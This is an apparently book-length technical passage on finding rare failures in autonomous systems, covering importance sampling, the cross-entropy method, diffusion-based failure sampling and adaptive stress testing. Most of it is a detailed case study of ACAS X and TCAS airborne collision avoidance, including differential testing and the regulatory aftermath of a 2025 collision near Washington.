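The most likely failure and the failure probability both depend on the disturbance model, and an error in the model can affect one much more than the other. If the wind is 20% more variable than the tester believes, the most likely failure is still a push of 1 at every step, but the failure probability rises from 0.00135 to 0.0062. If, instead, any two pushes have a correlation of 0.2, the most likely failure is again unchanged, but the probability rises to about 0.031, 23 times the original figure. An error in the shape of the distribution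 can also change the most likely failure, because in a model with many more extreme gusts, failure can be most likely to come from one violent gust.

An engineer with a rough disturbance model may still get a useful failure path from it, but should be much more cautious about quoting a probability. Certification needs the probability of failure, as Corso and colleagues point out, but a single failure path can't provide it.

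### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability from far fewer runs than direct Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws the disturbances from a different distribution, the proposal, that makes failures common. Each failing run is then weighted by p/q, its likelihood under the disturbance model divided by its likelihood under the proposal. For example, a failing run that is ten times as likely under the proposal counts as a tenth of a failure. Harmless runs count as zero, and the average over all runs is an unbiased estimate, provided that the proposal can produce every kind of failure.

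For the drone, a good proposal keeps the standard deviation of each push at 1 but moves its mean from 0 to 1, so that the runs scatter around the most likely failure. Half of them then fail. A failing run with total push T is weighted by e^(4.5 − T), which is about 0.011 for a run that only just fails. Estimating the failure probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 340 runs, compared with 74,000 by direct simulation. The density of the most likely failure does not measure risk, but the tester can use its location to decide where to sample.

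Lipkis and Agogino, both at NASA, run adaptive stress testing first and then sample around its result to estimate the probability of failure. At each step there is a small chance of drawing from the original disturbance model instead, which keeps the importance weights from becoming enormous. They tested the method on a simulated small aircraft that drifts in gusty wind on its way to a runway and fails if it lands too far to either side. The aircraft makes no corrections, so a formula gives the true failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million sampling runs, their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. Direct simulation would have needed more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure. However, the standard error was 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so the estimate establishes little more than the order of magnitude.

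Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the drone fails when the total push reaches 9 in either direction, which doubles the failure probability to 0.0027. The proposal centred on pushes of +1 would produce a failure to the left about once in a billion runs, so the tester would get 0.00135 again, with a small standard error and no sign that half the failures were missing. Lipkis and Agogino handle several known failures by building a proposal around each one and picking one of these proposals at random for each run. Picking a new one at every step would not work, because pushes to the left and right would cancel out.

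The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures, meaning the disturbance model restricted to failing paths. Every run would fail and carry the same weight, so the estimate would have no error. But constructing it requires the probability the tester is trying to find. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) works towards it by estimating the probability of failure from each state of the simulation. A drone that has drifted by 9 after six steps has an even chance of failing without any push from the proposal, while one that has drifted by 3 needs strong pushes in the last three steps. A proposal with fixed means gives both the same average push. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) applies the idea to systems whose inner workings the tester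 cannot see.

### The cross-entropy method

To find a proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, the tester first picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means. The algorithm then repeatedly draws a batch of runs, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, fits the distribution to them, and draws the next batch from the fitted distribution.

On the drone, with large batches and the standard deviations held at 1, this takes two rounds. The best tenth of the runs in the first batch have a total push of at least 3.8 and average 0.59 per step. The algorithm draws the second batch with that mean, and just over a tenth of the runs fail. It then fits the distribution to those failures, weighting each one by p/q as in importance sampling, and gets a mean of 1.09. This is the average push per step in failures drawn from p, slightly more than the push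 of 1 in the most likely failure.

The family of distributions used in the cross-entropy method limits which failures it can find. A single bell curve cannot represent the failures of a drone that fails both to the left and to the right. In Wang and colleagues' four-way intersection experiments, when the second car came from the opposite road, the method produced too few failures of two kinds and far too many of a third, rare kind.

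### Sampling the whole range of failures

If a tester can draw failures in proportion to how often they would occur, the sample shows which kinds of failure exist and how common each one is. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, treated this as Bayesian inference, working out which disturbances probably caused a run to fail. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves through the space of disturbances by following the slope of the likelihood. Since a run either fails or doesn't, the condition for failure has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a narrow bell curve over the miss distance, whose height rises smoothly as a run gets closer to failing. To avoid getting stuck on one kind of failure, they started many searches from different points.

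For a pendulum balanced by a neural network, 98% of the samples were failures, compared with 0.3% of random runs. The figures were 78% and 0.05% for a car at a crosswalk, and 16% and 0.003% for a lunar lander. The pendulum fell more easily to one side. Failures on that side had a mean log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −28.1 on the other. The two kinds of failure also developed differently. In some of the less likely ones, the pendulum paused before falling. A search for the most likely failure would have concentrated on the side where the pendulum fell more easily.

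The pendulum is a less tidy system than the drone, and its results also show a gap between typical and most likely failures. The average log-likelihood was −24.7 and the highest was −8.2, so the most likely failure in the sample was about 14 million times as likely as one with the average score. Some of the gap may come from differences in path length.

The method requires a differentiable simulator and controller because it calculates how a small change in any disturbance would alter the outcome. It therefore doesn't work on the compiled, black-box software that adaptive stress testing can handle.

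*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. This model generates disturbances for a requested level of robustness. The algorithm starts from 10,000 random runs. In each round, it lowers its robustness threshold to a level that a fixed share of the latest runs (30% or 50%) reached, retrains the network on all runs below the threshold, and uses it to generate disturbances intended to bring the system still closer to failure.

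They compared it with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy method that could fit two bell curves. Their measure of coverage was the share of 1,000 true failures, found by random simulation, that had a generated failure close by. Collecting the true failures for the lunar lander took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. These are the results on their two hardest problems, the lander and the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground:

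| Problem | Method | Share of runs that fail after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

The low coverage of adaptive stress testing is no surprise, because a perfect solver would return the same atypical path every time. A more serious weakness is that its F-16 failure rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across five seeds. Since the mean was 41%, that is only possible if the search nearly always found failures on some seeds and almost never did on others. Engineers who run it once on such a problem could easily find no failures.

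The comparison did not measure how likely each method's best failure was, so it cannot show which method finds the most likely one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) scores each task separately: falsification by the share of runs that fail, the search for the most likely failure by the highest likelihood found, and probability estimation by several other measures. It uses one method for all three tasks, building a statistical model of where the system fails. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), also treats falsification and failure probability estimation within a single framework, alongside formal methods that can prove that simpler systems have no failures.

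## Near mid-air collisions with the ACAS X collision avoidance system

In 2015, Lee and colleagues tested prototype software for ACAS X, the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing. The prototype was hard to test because it rarely failed and the testers could not see its internal workings. They described the experiments in full in a 2020 journal article.

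### What the system tells pilots

Large airliners already carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last safeguard in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout both fail. The FAA issued the rule requiring it in 1989, three years after a collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026). TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates the time until each one is closest, and alerts the pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory instructs them to change or hold their vertical speed, and pilots train to obey it immediately.

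| Resolution advisory | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|
| Do not climb (or descend) | Stay level or move the other way |
| Do not climb (or descend) faster than a stated rate | Keep the vertical speed within that limit |
| Maintain | Keep the present vertical speed |
| Climb (or descend) at 1,500 feet per minute | Accelerate to that rate at a quarter of g, the acceleration of gravity |
| Climb (or descend) at 2,500 feet per minute | Accelerate at a third of g. This advisory can only follow the weaker one in the same direction |

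Resolution advisories usually come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and their timing matters a great deal. Suppose a pilot in level flight takes five seconds to react to an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains about 460 feet if the instruction comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, but only about 86 feet if it comes ten seconds before.

The stress tests counted a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a failure. If two aircraft were on course to meet at the same altitude and only one maneuvered, a gain of 86 feet would not prevent one. When both aircraft carry the equipment, their systems exchange messages so that they don't direct both pilots to climb or both to descend.

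ACAS X gives pilots the same advisories as TCAS, but its designers developed the logic differently. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand, simulating a large collection of encounters, studying the ones that went badly, adjusting the logic and simulating again (Kochenderfer, 2010). For ACAS X, the designers assigned penalties to close encounters and to each type of advisory. A computer then found the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation by dynamic programming, which solves a decision process by working backwards from its end. According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, the results fill 80 megabytes of look-up tables, which the system consults in flight. Adaptive stress testing poses the same kind of decision problem, but its goal is to find likely failures rather than avoid them.

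In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. Some risk remains, partly because pilots take time to respond.

### Searching a program that hides its state

The FAA supplied the prototype as a binary, a compiled program that the testers could run but not read. The program kept a memory of the encounter so far, which the testers could not inspect, save or restore. They therefore could not use the usual method of searching a tree of possibilities, in which an algorithm saves each situation and returns to it later to try something else.

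Lee and colleagues got around this with random seeds. A random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed. At each time step, their solver picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw that second's disturbances from the disturbance model. To return to the situation twelve seconds into a run, the solver restarts the simulator and feeds it the same twelve seeds. The solver can therefore use the list of seeds to identify a situation whose details are hidden.

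This also saves a lot of programming. Large simulators often have many components, each with its own memory, and combining these into one description of the state would be tedious and error-prone. With seeds, the tester only needs to be able to set the seed of the simulator's random number generator.

Seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 1,041 may produce a gentle turn and seed 1,042 a steep descent, so the solver can't improve a promising disturbance by changing its seed slightly. It can only draw another seed. Drawing seeds uniformly is equivalent to sampling from the disturbance model, so extreme disturbances are as rare in the search as they are in the model. A more open simulator can give the solver direct access to the disturbances, as in the "gray-box" mode of AdaStress.

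### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

The solver was a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a type of algorithm best known for playing board games such as Go. It builds a tree that starts from the beginning of the encounter. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a list of seeds leads to. Every run of the simulation goes through the following steps:

1. *Widening.* At each node already in the tree, the solver checks whether the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings. If so, it draws a new random seed and uses that.
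2. *Selection.* Otherwise it picks one of the node's existing seeds, the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average return of the runs that used the seed at this node, n is the number of those runs, and c is a constant. The second term is the exploration bonus, which favours seeds that the solver has rarely tried.
3. *Expansion.* When the run reaches a situation that is not in the tree, the solver adds a node for it.
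4. *Rollout.* From there, the solver picks seeds at random until the run ends in a near mid-air collision or reaches its limit of 50 steps.
5. *Update.* The solver adds up the rewards and adjusts the average Q of each seed it used inside the tree.
6. *Record.* If the run's return is the highest so far, the solver stores its complete list of seeds.

The best run will probably get most of its seeds from a rollout, and the tree doesn't store those, so without the record the solver could find a failure and lose it.

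Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 2,000 runs, a seed at the start of the tree gets an exploration bonus of about 113 if the solver has tried it six times, and about 39 if the solver has tried it 50 times. The solver will then choose the seed it has tried less often unless that seed's average return is at least 74 points lower.

### How much of a path the tree controls

The first step, progressive widening, is there because the supply of seeds is practically endless. A solver that could always draw a new one would never try any seed twice, so it would learn nothing about which openings are promising. The published settings are k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which give these numbers for the first step of an encounter:

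| Runs so far | Seeds at the first step | Average tries per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 26 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 320 | 6.3 |

With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.85, the first step would have only 23 seeds after 2,000 runs, and each would get almost 90 tries. The published settings make the search try more seeds at the first step, with fewer runs for each.

They also keep the tree shallow. If a first-step seed is tried six times, the first try only adds a node and finishes with a rollout, and the other five are split between two second-step seeds. Each of those is tried two or three times, which is enough for one third-step seed. An average branch is therefore three or four seeds long, in encounters that last about 40 steps. Branches with high returns are visited more and grow longer, but random rollouts still supply most of the disturbances on most paths.

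The search is thus close to random simulation with a carefully chosen opening. Choosing the opening carefully may be enough because a turn or climb that begins in the first few seconds tends to continue, so it affects much of the rest of the simulation. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The settings also affect how strongly the search favors likely failures. If the miss distance was in feet, as in the definition of a near mid-air collision, the 74 points above equal 74 feet of separation. The two-aircraft failures whose likelihoods Lee and colleagues report have path densities of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whose logarithms differ by only 2.5. The exploration bonus far outweighs differences of that size while the tree is growing, so likelihood matters mainly in the last step, when the solver compares complete runs. The path it returns is therefore only the most likely failure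 among those it reached in 2,000 runs.

One advantage of measuring separation in feet is that a failure should nearly always outrank a harmless run, even without a large event reward. The aircraft in a harmless run are always at least 100 feet apart, which subtracts at least 100 points from its score, while the published failures in these searches have log-likelihoods between about −14 and −40.

### The encounters and the results

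For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting configurations from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of US airspace. They chose configurations that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and ran a separate search from each one. The same model supplied the disturbances, which were the pilots' own commands for speed, turning and climbing or descending. Everything else in the simulation was deterministic:

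- Both aircraft carried the same prototype of ACAS X, and its sensors had no noise.
- Pilots obeyed every advisory exactly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one.
- During the first five seconds, a pilot carried on flying as intended. During later delays, the pilot kept following the previous advisory.
- Advisories controlled only vertical movement, so turns and changes of speed stayed random throughout.

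The encounters with three aircraft used a simpler starting model. It spaced the aircraft equally around a circle, all heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Each of these 100 searches had 1,000 runs instead of 2,000.

The searches found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods equal computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more failures as the time increased, while direct simulation found none at any time limit they tried. Comparing by time was fair to direct simulation, which doesn't have to maintain a tree.

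Neither the 18% nor the truck's 94.6% is a collision rate. Of about six million encounters simulated from the Lincoln Laboratory model with a later version of ACAS X, roughly one in 5,700 resulted in a near mid-air collision.

### How two aircraft came too close

Several failures came from an unlucky crossing during the pilot's reaction time. In one of them, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb while it was still above the second. The pilot took five seconds to respond, and by then the first aircraft had passed below the second, so its climb took it towards the second aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet in five seconds, so a crossing like this can happen without extreme manoeuvres.

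Fast turns made such crossings worse. In one encounter, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly, and they ended up almost head-on. A fast turn shortens the time until the aircraft meet, and ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion by tracking its distance, direction and altitude. Lee and colleagues considered the combination very unlikely in real operations.

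Two further groups depended on unusual behaviour by pilots. In the first, a pilot manoeuvred against an advisory during the five-second delay before complying. ACAS X seemed able to resolve most such cases, and generally failed only when the flying was very aggressive. In the second, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other, leaving too little time for any advisory to help. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary encounters.

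Most of the failures had more than one cause. In the encounter with the unlucky crossing, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover, and the first aircraft had manoeuvred vertically twice before it received any advisory.

### The three-aircraft coordination fault

The most important failure involved three aircraft that all followed ACAS X's instructions. It arises because the systems coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to decide which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of these decisions.

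In six of the eight outcomes, the decisions are consistent. One aircraft receives two messages to climb, another receives two to descend, and the third receives one of each. The third aircraft stays level while the others pass above and below it. In the other two outcomes, the decisions are circular: A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Every aircraft then has conflicting messages, and all three receive the same advisory with the same vertical rate. They comply, gain no vertical separation and keep converging. The example that Lee and colleagues show ends in a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds.

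A circular ordering should be uncommon, since aircraft at clearly different altitudes are easy to put in a consistent order. But it can arise without anyone behaving strangely, so its likelihood was relatively high. The path density of the coordination failure was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. For another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above, it was 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, nearly six billion times lower. Ranking by likelihood was useful here because it put a design fault far ahead of an encounter that Lee and colleagues were unsure any advisory could have resolved.

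When Lee and colleagues reported the coordination failure to the ACAS X developers, they learned that the TCAS and ACAS X teams already knew about it and were working on it. Still, the solver found the fault within 1,000 runs with no knowledge of the coordination rules, which is good evidence for the method.

The other results also went to the developers to help them weigh the remaining risk, and became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. Lee and colleagues don't name any software change that resulted from the two-aircraft failures.

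### What the searches leave open

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into categories by hand, which is feasible for 18 encounters but not for thousands. A person sorting by hand can also miss unexpected patterns. Lee and colleagues also developed an algorithm that groups such failures automatically.

Each search kept its starting configuration fixed, and the path likelihood covers only what happens afterwards. A failure can therefore score well because the aircraft started in a very unusual position from which ordinary flying leads to a near collision. This makes the densities of failures from different starting positions only a rough guide to which failure is more likely in real flight. The six-billion-fold gap above is probably too large for this effect to reverse the order, but a tenfold gap could easily be meaningless.

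Some of the failures are also less likely in reality than in the model. In a real cockpit, a traffic advisory alerts the pilots well before the first resolution advisory, so they are unlikely to accelerate suddenly towards the other aircraft. The simulation left out the effect of traffic advisories, and its pilots chose commands as if unaware of the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these sudden manoeuvres are rarer than their model predicts.

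In 82 of the two-aircraft searches and 75 of the three-aircraft searches, the solver found no near mid-air collision. Either none was reachable from the starting position or the solver missed it, and the result doesn't show which. Searches with more computing time found failures that shorter ones had missed, so a search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. In theory, tree search with progressive widening converges on the best solution, but only as the number of runs grows without limit.

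The stress tests used the same encounter model as some of the main safety evaluations of ACAS X, so any mistake in that model would affect both in the same way. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that this matters especially for ACAS X because designers tune its cost function using simulation results. Tuning can fit the system to the quirks of the simulator, so Stroeve wants approval tests to use different models from those used in design.

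### Pilots who respond late or not at all

Lee and colleagues let the search control how pilots flew on their own initiative, but not how quickly they obeyed advisories. Stroeve's simulations suggest that pilots' responses to advisories matter more. Each simulation involved two aircraft that would have a near mid-air collision if no one intervened. Either both had TCAS or both had ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. Four sets of 50,000 encounters covered straight paths, turns, changes in vertical speed, and turns combined with changes in vertical speed. The simulated sensors made errors, and the simulated pilots varied in how long they took to respond, how strongly they manoeuvred, and whether they responded at all.

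Pilot performance was typically the largest source of the remaining near mid-air collisions for both systems, and it made much more difference than the choice between them. Encounter geometry usually came second and sensor errors last. The size of the effect depended heavily on how Stroeve modelled the pilots. The encounters were not weighted by how often they occur, so the results can be used to compare causes but not to estimate how common collisions are.

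One of Stroeve's examples closely resembles the crossing failures. Two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa turn towards a conflict. If both pilots respond in the standard way, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart vertically. If one pilot ignores every advisory, they still pass 450 feet apart. But if both pilots respond and one is slow, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision, because the slow pilot has only just begun to follow the first advisory when ACAS X reverses it. The searches by Lee and colleagues could not have found this failure, since every simulated pilot had the same fixed delays.

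Small sensor errors can also change the outcome. In another encounter, only one pilot responds. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With slightly different altitude readings, it can tell the pilot to descend faster, and the aircraft nearly collide. Safety studies have usually simulated an encounter once without errors and then added a random altitude error to the final separation. That method cannot capture a changed advisory. In Stroeve's three sets of encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed, simulating the altitude errors directly raised the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision for ACAS Xa by 10%, 20% and 63%. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues had already pointed out in *Modeling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*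 (2020) that existing validation methods include little of this uncertainty.

These studies used ordinary random simulation, which estimates how much each source of variation contributes but doesn't look for the most likely failure. A tester could add the pilots' delays and the sensor errors to the disturbances the solver searches over, and Lee and colleagues mention both as possible extensions. A sensible model would make an eight-second delay fairly likely, so I expect such a search would find more plausible failures than sudden dives towards other aircraft.

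### Approved in 2018, still not in service

RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues expected airlines to adopt it widely in the near future, but according to the NTSB, no ACAS Xa system was in operation when the agency completed its 2026 report. European regulators recognised the standard only in March 2025, and until then Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that could not be certified for European airspace. The FAA has certified no new TCAS designs since March 2022, but manufacturers may still produce existing ones, and no US rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS X.

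The NTSB report concerns the collision of a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS issues none below 900 feet during a descent. Designers chose this cut-off because aircraft on the ground were triggering alerts in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the cut-off stayed at 900 feet. A stress test that began below 900 feet would find this gap at once, but it would only confirm a limit the designers set on purpose.

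ACAS Xa has the same cut-off for resolution advisories. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents NTSB simulations of the accident in which ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. Lowering the cut-off to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. The lower cut-off matters more than the earlier traffic advisory, because a traffic advisory does not tell pilots how to manoeuvre.

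The Air Current reported that the NTSB then recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory. It added that the FAA agreed to update the standards, possibly including the cut-off altitudes, but did not commit to requiring the system. Congress has also considered a mandate. The ALERT Act would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, according to a House Transportation Committee summary (2026). The House passed it in March 2026, after a Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, had failed in the House. *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (AIN, 2026) reported that in June the two chambers were still divided over how to mandate ACAS X, ADS-B In (equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast), or both. In November, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported an agreement that included ADS-B In requirements, with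 the provisions on military aircraft still under negotiation.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* uses deep reinforcement learning instead of tree search to look for failures in a prototype of ACAS sXu, another member of the ACAS X family. ACAS sXu is meant for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight.

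## Where ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not

Before replacing TCAS with ACAS X, a regulator needs to know whether the new system introduces new dangers. Average collision risk doesn't show this, because ACAS X could prevent most of the near collisions that TCAS allows and still cause a few that TCAS would have prevented. An ordinary stress test of ACAS X also finds encounters in which both systems would fail, such as a sudden dive towards another aircraft.

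Differential adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path on which the system under test fails but a baseline system does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

### Two simulations and one list of seeds

There are two simpler ways to look for such cases. A tester can simulate random encounters with ACAS X, replay each near collision with TCAS, and keep the ones that TCAS avoids. This takes a very large number of runs, because ACAS X rarely fails and TCAS must succeed in the same encounter. The tester can instead run an ordinary stress test on ACAS X and replay the failures with TCAS. This finds failures faster, but the search doesn't take TCAS into account, so it can use all its runs refining an encounter in which both systems fail and miss a slightly less likely one in which only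 ACAS X fails.

The differential method runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and the other with TCAS on both. The starting positions, pilot model and aircraft physics are the same in each copy. Each second, the solver picks one seed for both copies and receives a single reward for the pair. The pair therefore behaves like one simulator that takes seeds, so Lee and colleagues could use their tree search unchanged. Searching one encounter took three hours on a single processor, twice as long as before.

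### The five terms of the reward

Here d₁ is the miss distance with ACAS X, d₂ is the miss distance with TCAS, and R_E is the event reward. The total reward for a pair of runs is the sum of five terms:

1. Add R_E if the ACAS X run ends in a near mid-air collision.
2. Subtract d₁ if the ACAS X run ends without one.
3. Subtract R_E if the TCAS run ends in a near mid-air collision.
4. Add d₂ if the TCAS run ends without one.
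5. At each step before the end, add the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both runs.

Leaving out the likelihoods, the four possible outcomes score as follows:

| ACAS X run | TCAS run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | Misses by d₂ | R_E + d₂ |
| Near collision | Near collision | 0 |
| Misses by d₁ | Misses by d₂ | d₂ − d₁ |
| Misses by d₁ | Near collision | −d₁ − R_E |

The event reward, R_E, has to be large. Suppose it is zero, and the aircraft miss by 600 feet with ACAS X and by 2,000 feet with TCAS. The pair scores 1,400, even though neither run comes close to a collision. If ACAS X fails and the aircraft miss by 700 feet with TCAS, which is what the tester is looking for, the score is only 700. Any R_E above 700 puts these two outcomes in the right order. In general, R_E should exceed the widest miss that the TCAS run can produce, plus an allowance for the likelihood terms.

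The ordinary search did not need a large event reward because it penalized harmless runs according to their miss distance. The fourth term removes that safeguard because it rewards separation in the TCAS run, even far beyond what safety requires. Capping d₂ at, say, 1,000 feet would make R_E easier to choose.

Lee and colleagues do not list R_E among their search settings. Its value matters because they checked only the ten highest-scoring paths from each search for near collisions. If R_E was small, ten harmless pairs could have pushed a real difference off that list.

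The 2018 formula for the fifth term includes likelihoods only until either run has a near collision. If ACAS X has one at second 36, the solver can then give the TCAS run very improbable disturbances for the remaining seconds without penalty. The 2020 version includes likelihoods until both runs have ended.

The 2018 experiments also heavily penalized paths on which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

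### When the two simulations drift apart

The same seed produces the same disturbances only until the two systems act differently, because the pilot model draws each command from a distribution that depends on the situation. Once TCAS has told a pilot to climb and ACAS X has not, the same seed may produce a gentle turn in one simulation and a sharp one in the other. ACAS X could then fail an encounter just because its aircraft happened to turn more sharply.

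Modellers of infectious disease have the same problem. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain that two runs with the same seed stay matched only until one uses a random number that the other does not. After that, each random number can serve a different purpose in the two runs. A vaccine that has no harmful effects can then appear to increase disease.

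The aircraft simulations are less exposed to this, because a new seed resets the random number generator every second. But within a step, a random number can still go to a different decision. A pilot who is following an advisory has no random vertical command, so if the program skips that draw, the next command uses a different number than it otherwise would. Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. In some of their applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

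Separate streams would not make the disturbances identical, because their distributions depend on the situation. A tester can check a particular failure by replaying the turns and speed changes from the ACAS X run in the TCAS run. If TCAS still keeps the aircraft apart, the difference in outcome is due to the different advisories.

### ACAS X alerts that come too late

Lee and colleagues ran the search in both directions, first with ACAS X as the system under test and then with TCAS. They used version 0.10.3 of ACAS Xa, a later prototype than the one in the single-system tests, and the current version of TCAS, 7.1. Each search had 3,000 runs.

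| System under test | Starting encounters | Paths returned | Paths with a near collision | Starts that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one ACAS X failure, one aircraft is climbing and the other descending, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off. Each aircraft covers at least 350 feet during the five-second reaction time, then about 300 feet more while levelling off at a quarter of g, which takes almost nine seconds. Together they need about 1,300 feet of vertical space, but they have less than that, so they pass through each other's altitude.

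ACAS X then strengthens its advisories in the original directions. The aircraft that was descending is now the lower one. ACAS X tells that aircraft's pilot to climb and the other pilot to descend. The aircraft converge again and have a near mid-air collision 40 seconds into the encounter. TCAS issues no resolution advisory in its version of the encounter, and the aircraft pass safely without one.

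In another encounter, one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 800 feet to level off after an advisory. ACAS X alerts that aircraft's pilot too late, while TCAS alerts both pilots earlier and prevents the near collision.

Lee and colleagues attribute these failures partly to ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which is also one of its main advantages. In a set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft, while TCAS alerted 252,656. Lee and colleagues judged all the ACAS X failures in this search to be rare in real operations. In a third example, the aircraft start in such odd positions that it is unclear how they could have reached them.

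### TCAS reversals and repeated crossings

The TCAS failures mostly involve advisories that arrive while the aircraft are crossing in altitude. In one encounter, two aircraft approach almost head-on at about the same altitude. At 17 seconds, one of them changes its vertical speed, and TCAS issues its first advisories just as they cross in altitude. Following these advisories brings the aircraft closer together, so TCAS reverses the advisories. The pilots take time to respond, so the aircraft cross a second time before the reversal takes effect. The reversal then makes them cross a third time, and they have a near mid-air collision at 40 seconds. ACAS X issues its advisories slightly earlier and never changes them.

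Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each system estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed. Both calculate it from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet. An aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute therefore appears level for five seconds and then seems to jump 25 feet. Treating that jump as one second of climbing would give a speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Both systems smooth the readings to avoid such errors, but ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter, which lags less behind a real change.

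In ordinary simulation of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X also had about half as many reversals (556 against 1,029) and altitude crossings (1,582 against 3,196) as TCAS. The examples found by the search show how a reversal or altitude crossing advisory can end in a near collision.

### What the counts can support

The search found 39 near collisions with TCAS and 28 with ACAS X, so TCAS had 39% more. Lee and colleagues call this reassuring because direct simulation also favors ACAS X. The difference is weak statistical evidence, since a fair coin tossed 67 times gives a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28 more than one time in five. Even this comparison treats the paths as independent, but the ten paths from one search share a starting position and often their first few seeds.

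Counting starting encounters is fairer and gives a split of 22 to 10. Flipping a fair coin 32 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. But the counts still depend on the reward and number of runs used in the search. If tree search finds TCAS failures more easily, TCAS could have the higher count even if its real failure rate is no higher.

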